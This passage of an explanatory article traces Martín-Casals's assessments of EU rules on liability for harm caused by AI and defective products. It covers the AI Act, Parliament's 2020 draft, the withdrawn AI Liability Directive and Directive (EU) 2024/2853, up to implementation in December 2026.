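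Martín-Casals took up the idea in 2022, crediting the group. He wrote that "it could suffice" for the victim to show that the unit was defective or that it caused the damage, and that its members would be jointly liable. When suppliers form a unit, this protects the victim better than the proportional shares in the Principles, although he suggested it only as a possibility.

His wording also differs from the group's, and the difference could matter if the heater and the platform each work as specified but together overheat the house. Under finding 29, the victim still has to show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, which may be impossible if neither is defective. If, as his wording suggests, she only has to show a defect in the unit as a whole, she can point to the combination. This would probably still not help after the collision between the two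 self-driving cars if they came from competing manufacturers, because such manufacturers do not market their cars together.

Joint liability can still produce different results in different countries. Martín-Casals considered a victim who sues the heater maker in time but lets her claim against the platform company expire. In Germany, the heater maker would still owe her €100,000 and could recover €40,000 from the platform company. Under the traditional French and Spanish approach, her claim against the heater maker would fall to €60,000, although some countries have developed other theories to limit this effect.

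He reported the argument that the French and Spanish approach may suit debtors who took on an obligation together, but not independent wrongdoers who may not know of each other. Suppliers in a unit fall between the two, since they have contracts with each other but may have promised the victim nothing. According to Martín-Casals, academics broadly agreed that a reform of Directive 85/374/EEC should deal with these questions. He regretted that the Commission's summary of its public consultation on the reform did not mention them.

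## What did he think of the EU's draft laws, and which proposals became law?

Between 2020 and 2024 the EU institutions worked on four texts that affect who pays for harm from AI. Parliament drafted a regulation on operators' liability in October 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, then an AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive in September 2022. Only the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive became law, both in 2024.

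Martín-Casals assessed these texts in three articles, and some of his views changed as the drafts did. When he wrote the first, in 2022, the product liability reform was still at the public consultation stage. By 2023 he could assess the Commission's two proposals. *Líneas generales de la nueva directiva europea de responsabilidad por los daños* (Martín-Casals, 2024) is based on the product liability text that Parliament approved that March, a few months before its final adoption.

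### The AI Act prevents harm but compensates no one

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that break the rules face fines. But Martín-Casals pointed out in 2022 that the draft Act contained no rules on compensation. If a badly trained system rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, fining the company does not compensate her.

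He accepted prevention as an aim, but he was concerned that much of the harm the Act aims to prevent, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, lies outside product liability, which covers death, injury and damage to property. Victims would have to rely on national law, where a breach of the Act would count as fault or as breach of a statutory duty. He concluded that the EU needed further common rules on liability because national laws differ so much, and that these rules would be for the sake of developers as well as victims.

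### Parliament's draft was "hasty"

Parliament wanted operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable and to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would be liable only for fault, but courts would presume they were at fault. An operator could avoid liability by proving, for example, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every available update.

Martín-Casals called the partly harmonised fault rules a valuable novelty. He also praised Parliament for letting a child claim for a parent's death even if the child was not yet born at the time. Otherwise he considered the draft hasty and wanted Parliament to rethink it in depth.

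Martín-Casals thought one problem was Parliament's definition of high risk. The size of a risk traditionally depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. Parliament added the system's autonomy and how it is used, which he thought were not necessarily related to the size of the risk. To count as high-risk, a system also had to appear on a list in an annex, and the list was still empty.

He was most critical of the compensation cap in Parliament's draft, which was €2 million per accident for death and injury, however many people were hurt. If a driverless car injured four people who each had losses of €1 million, they would share €2 million and recover half of their losses. If an ordinary car had hit them, EU law would have required insurance of at least €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident, and Member States can set higher amounts. Spain's limit for injuries is €70 million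 per accident.

The draft also left out compensation for pain and suffering, which in some countries is the largest part of a low-income victim's compensation. Relatives of someone killed could claim lost support only if the deceased had a legal duty to support them, so an unmarried partner might get nothing.

Parliament could have corrected all this by raising the caps and widening the list of losses. His more fundamental objection was that the rules overlapped with product liability. The victim would generally have to prove a defect if the backend operator (a cloud company, say) was also the system's producer, but not otherwise. Two victims of the same kind of cloud failure could therefore have very different claims. Martín-Casals cited the German scholar Gerhard Wagner, who saw this as a second category of product liability alongside the first.

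### The AI Liability Directive helped with half of the causal chain

In 2022 the Commission proposed a different approach, the AI Liability Directive. As Martín-Casals explained in 2023, it would have left fault liability to national law and changed only how claimants prove it. It covered every kind of harm that national law compensates, so the rejected job applicant could have used it.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the company behind a high-risk system to disclose evidence. An applicant could have asked for this order before suing if the company had refused her request for the evidence and she had enough other evidence to make her claim plausible. The court would have had to protect trade secrets. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care.

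Article 4 dealt with causation. If the applicant proved that the employer had ignored the system's instructions for use, and that those instructions were meant to prevent discrimination, the court would have presumed that this affected her score, provided such an effect was reasonably likely. Martín-Casals stressed that the presumption covered only the link between the fault and the system's output. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, in this case that she was rejected because of her low score. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

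He questioned why the Commission limited disclosure to high-risk systems, since a low-risk system can be just as hard to understand. He found a likely answer in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), which is that the AI Act requires detailed records only for high-risk systems, so a court could expect to find them only for those systems. The disclosure rule would also have given companies another reason to keep the records. This is a sensible practical reason for the limit, but the rule would not have helped someone harmed by a complex system outside the high-risk list.

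In 2024 he added a reservation about the directive setting only a minimum level of protection for victims. Countries could have gone further, for example with strict liability. He saw this freedom as a great advantage but also as a serious risk to uniform law.

The proposal did not become law. Herbosa Martínez (2024) described it as deadlocked. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The decision also fitted a wider political effort to avoid rules that might hold back innovation and competitiveness.

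### The product liability reform

The law changed most in product liability. In 2022, Martín-Casals argued that a "product" should include the digital content and services that a device needs in order to work. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers software however the customer gets it, including by online subscription (Article 4). A digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its use. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer who builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

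The Directive also covers defects that appear after sale, as he had wanted. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider its ability to keep learning (Article 7). A manufacturer that still controls a product's software cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, if the cause was an update or the lack of a necessary safety update (Article 11(2)). Martín-Casals agreed with the substance but disliked the drafting, which refers to placing on the market, putting into service and the period of the manufacturer's control. He would have preferred a single test based on when the manufacturer loses control.

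Martín-Casals also suggested in 2023 that an AI system's performance below the human standard should perhaps create a rebuttable presumption of defect, because such systems are supposed to perform much better than people. The EU kept its older test, based on the safety that people are entitled to expect. He thought this test still allowed weighing a product's overall benefits against its risks, and his Girona colleague Solé Feliu (2025) reached the same conclusion about the final text.

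#### Proof

Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose evidence, but only once the victim has sued. Martín-Casals saw no good reason for this restriction. A victim may have to sue just to find out whether she has a case. The final text also made the duty reciprocal, so a defendant can ask for the victim's evidence.

Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product doesn't meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use. Once the defect is established, the court can also presume causation. Martín-Casals considered this presumption very powerful because it covers the whole causal chain and applies to every product, not just AI.

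He changed his mind about how far the presumption of causation goes. In 2023 he read the draft to mean that if a victim proves that her battery was defective and that such a defect can cause fires, the court presumes that the defect caused her fire. In his view, a recital in the 2024 text ruled this out, and the presumption now applies only if experience of similar cases shows that such fires normally result from the defect.

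A further rule helps victims who face excessive difficulty in proving their case because of technical or scientific complexity. They only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is "likely" for the court to presume it. He argued that "likely" does not mean a probability above 50 per cent, because a victim who reached that level would already have proved the point and would not need a presumption. This is convincing for common-law courts, where a probability above 50 per cent is enough for proof. In countries that require near certainty, a victim at 51 per cent has not yet proved the point and would still benefit from a presumption. His reading is still better for victims, since it suggests that a lower probability could be enough.

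#### The defence for undiscoverable defects

The 1985 Directive let each country decide whether producers could use the development risk defence. In 2022 the Commission proposed to make every country allow it. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it altogether, and France and Spain for certain products, so Martín-Casals expected considerable resistance.

The final text keeps the defence (Article 11(1)(e)) but lets countries that already exclude it continue to do so. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate (Article 18). In 2023, Martín-Casals criticised the Commission for not reconsidering what counts as undiscoverable now that scientific information is so much easier to find than in 1985.

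#### Victims and losses left out

Only human beings can claim under the new Directive. Martín-Casals thought this produced a paradox in Spain, where non-profit associations and owners' associations can count as consumers. If defective smart lighting burns down the entrance hall of a block of flats, the owners' association could lose a claim it has under the 1985 rules.

The Directive also excludes property used only for work. Martín-Casals had suggested reconsidering this exclusion because losing data can be catastrophic for a business. Victims can now claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but not if they use the data professionally. If a defective update wrecks a laptop that a freelance translator also uses at home, she can claim for the laptop but not for her translations. He therefore expected the new rule on data to have very little practical effect.

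A recital confirms that invasion of privacy and discrimination alone do not give rise to a claim. Because the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, the rejected job applicant must still rely on national law, as Martín-Casals wrote in 2022.

He had several other complaints:

- **Time limits.** Claims expire after ten years. The Commission proposed 15 for injuries that take long to appear, which he said would solve nothing. The final text allows 25, but he would have preferred no such limit for personal injury, as in France and the Netherlands.
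- **Online marketplaces.** He found the rules too lenient, given how much control platforms can have over what they sell.
- **Compensation funds.** Article 8 allows countries to set up funds for victims who cannot find a liable or solvent defendant. He thought this looked like a last-minute improvisation that left open how much victims would receive.
- **Claims between companies.** A heater maker may have to pay a victim because the court presumed a defect. If it then tries to recover a share from the company behind a faulty update, it may not have the benefit of the same presumption. The final Directive still leaves such claims to national law (Article 14).

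### What became of the 2019 proposals

The table compares the main proposals of the Commission's expert group with what followed. "Product proposal" means the Commission's 2022 draft of the new Product Liability Directive.

| Expert group, 2019 | Parliament, 2020 | Commission, 2022 | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | Yes, for listed high-risk systems (Art. 4) | No | No; manufacturers and others in the supply chain are liable for defects (Art. 8) |
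| Easier proof | Presumed fault for other AI systems (Art. 8) | AI Liability Directive, Art. 4; product proposal, Art. 9 | Presumptions of defect and causation (Art. 10) |
| Logging and access to data | Producers must give information (Art. 8) | Disclosure: AI Liability Directive, Art. 3; product proposal, Art. 8 | Disclosure (Art. 9), but no duty to log |
| Producer liability for updates | No separate rule; operators must install updates to disprove fault (Art. 8) | Product proposal, Art. 10(2) | Yes (Art. 11(2)) |
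| No development risk defence | Not covered | Defence compulsory (product proposal, Art. 10(1)(e)) | Defence kept, with limited exceptions (Arts. 11 and 18) |
| No legal personality for AI | Liability falls on people and companies (Art. 3) | Same (product proposal, Art. 7) | Same (Art. 8) |

The clearest sign of the report's influence is the term "backend operator", which Martín-Casals attributes to the expert group and which Parliament defined in Article 3 of its draft. That draft never became law. The other similarities are weaker evidence. For example, the presumptions that follow from withheld evidence and broken safety rules closely resemble findings 22 and 24, but the ideas could have reached the Commission by another route. In 2022 the European Law Institute responded to the Commission's consultation with detailed reform proposals. At least three of the seven people who wrote them,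 Koch, Wendehorst and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, had also sat on the expert group.

The Directive does not include the group's proposal, which Martín-Casals had taken up, to make suppliers jointly liable when they form a "commercial and technological unit". The nearest equivalent is the rule that treats some digital services as components. If a heater cannot work without an online platform and the heater's maker has agreed to the connection, a defect in the platform can make the maker and the platform company jointly liable. But the victim still has to establish a defect, if necessary with the help of a presumption.

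### The position in December 2026

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to adapt their laws to the new Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. For years to come, two people injured by identical robots may have different rights because one robot reached the market a few weeks before the other.

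Countries have little room to depart from the Directive, and in 2023 Martín-Casals wondered whether a regulation, which applies directly without national legislation, would have been more suitable. Spain can still keep its existing exclusions from the development risk defence and decide whether to create a compensation fund. He was sceptical about the fund because Spanish governments had been able to introduce compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund for defective products since 1994 and had never done so. *Liability for defective products* (2025) includes a proposal for how Spain should implement the Directive.

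Strict liability for operators is still being debated. In July 2025 Parliament published a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (PE 776.426), by Andrea Bertolini, who had criticised the expert group's report four years earlier. He argued for a special strict liability rule for high-risk AI systems, under which victims would sue a single operator. The study does not bind Parliament, and only the Commission can propose such a law.

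Such a rule would help most when nobody can point to a defect, as in a collision between two flawless driverless cars. Victims would also not have to work out whom to sue. But Martín-Casals's objections to Parliament's 2020 draft apply here too, since the risks of AI depend partly on the activity and a separate regime can overlap with product liability. The choice of which systems to cover would also matter, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes both software that screens job applicants and software that helps run the water supply, and a rule designed for physical accidents may not suit both. In countries where keepers of cars are already strictly liable, the rule would matter more for delivery robots than for cars.
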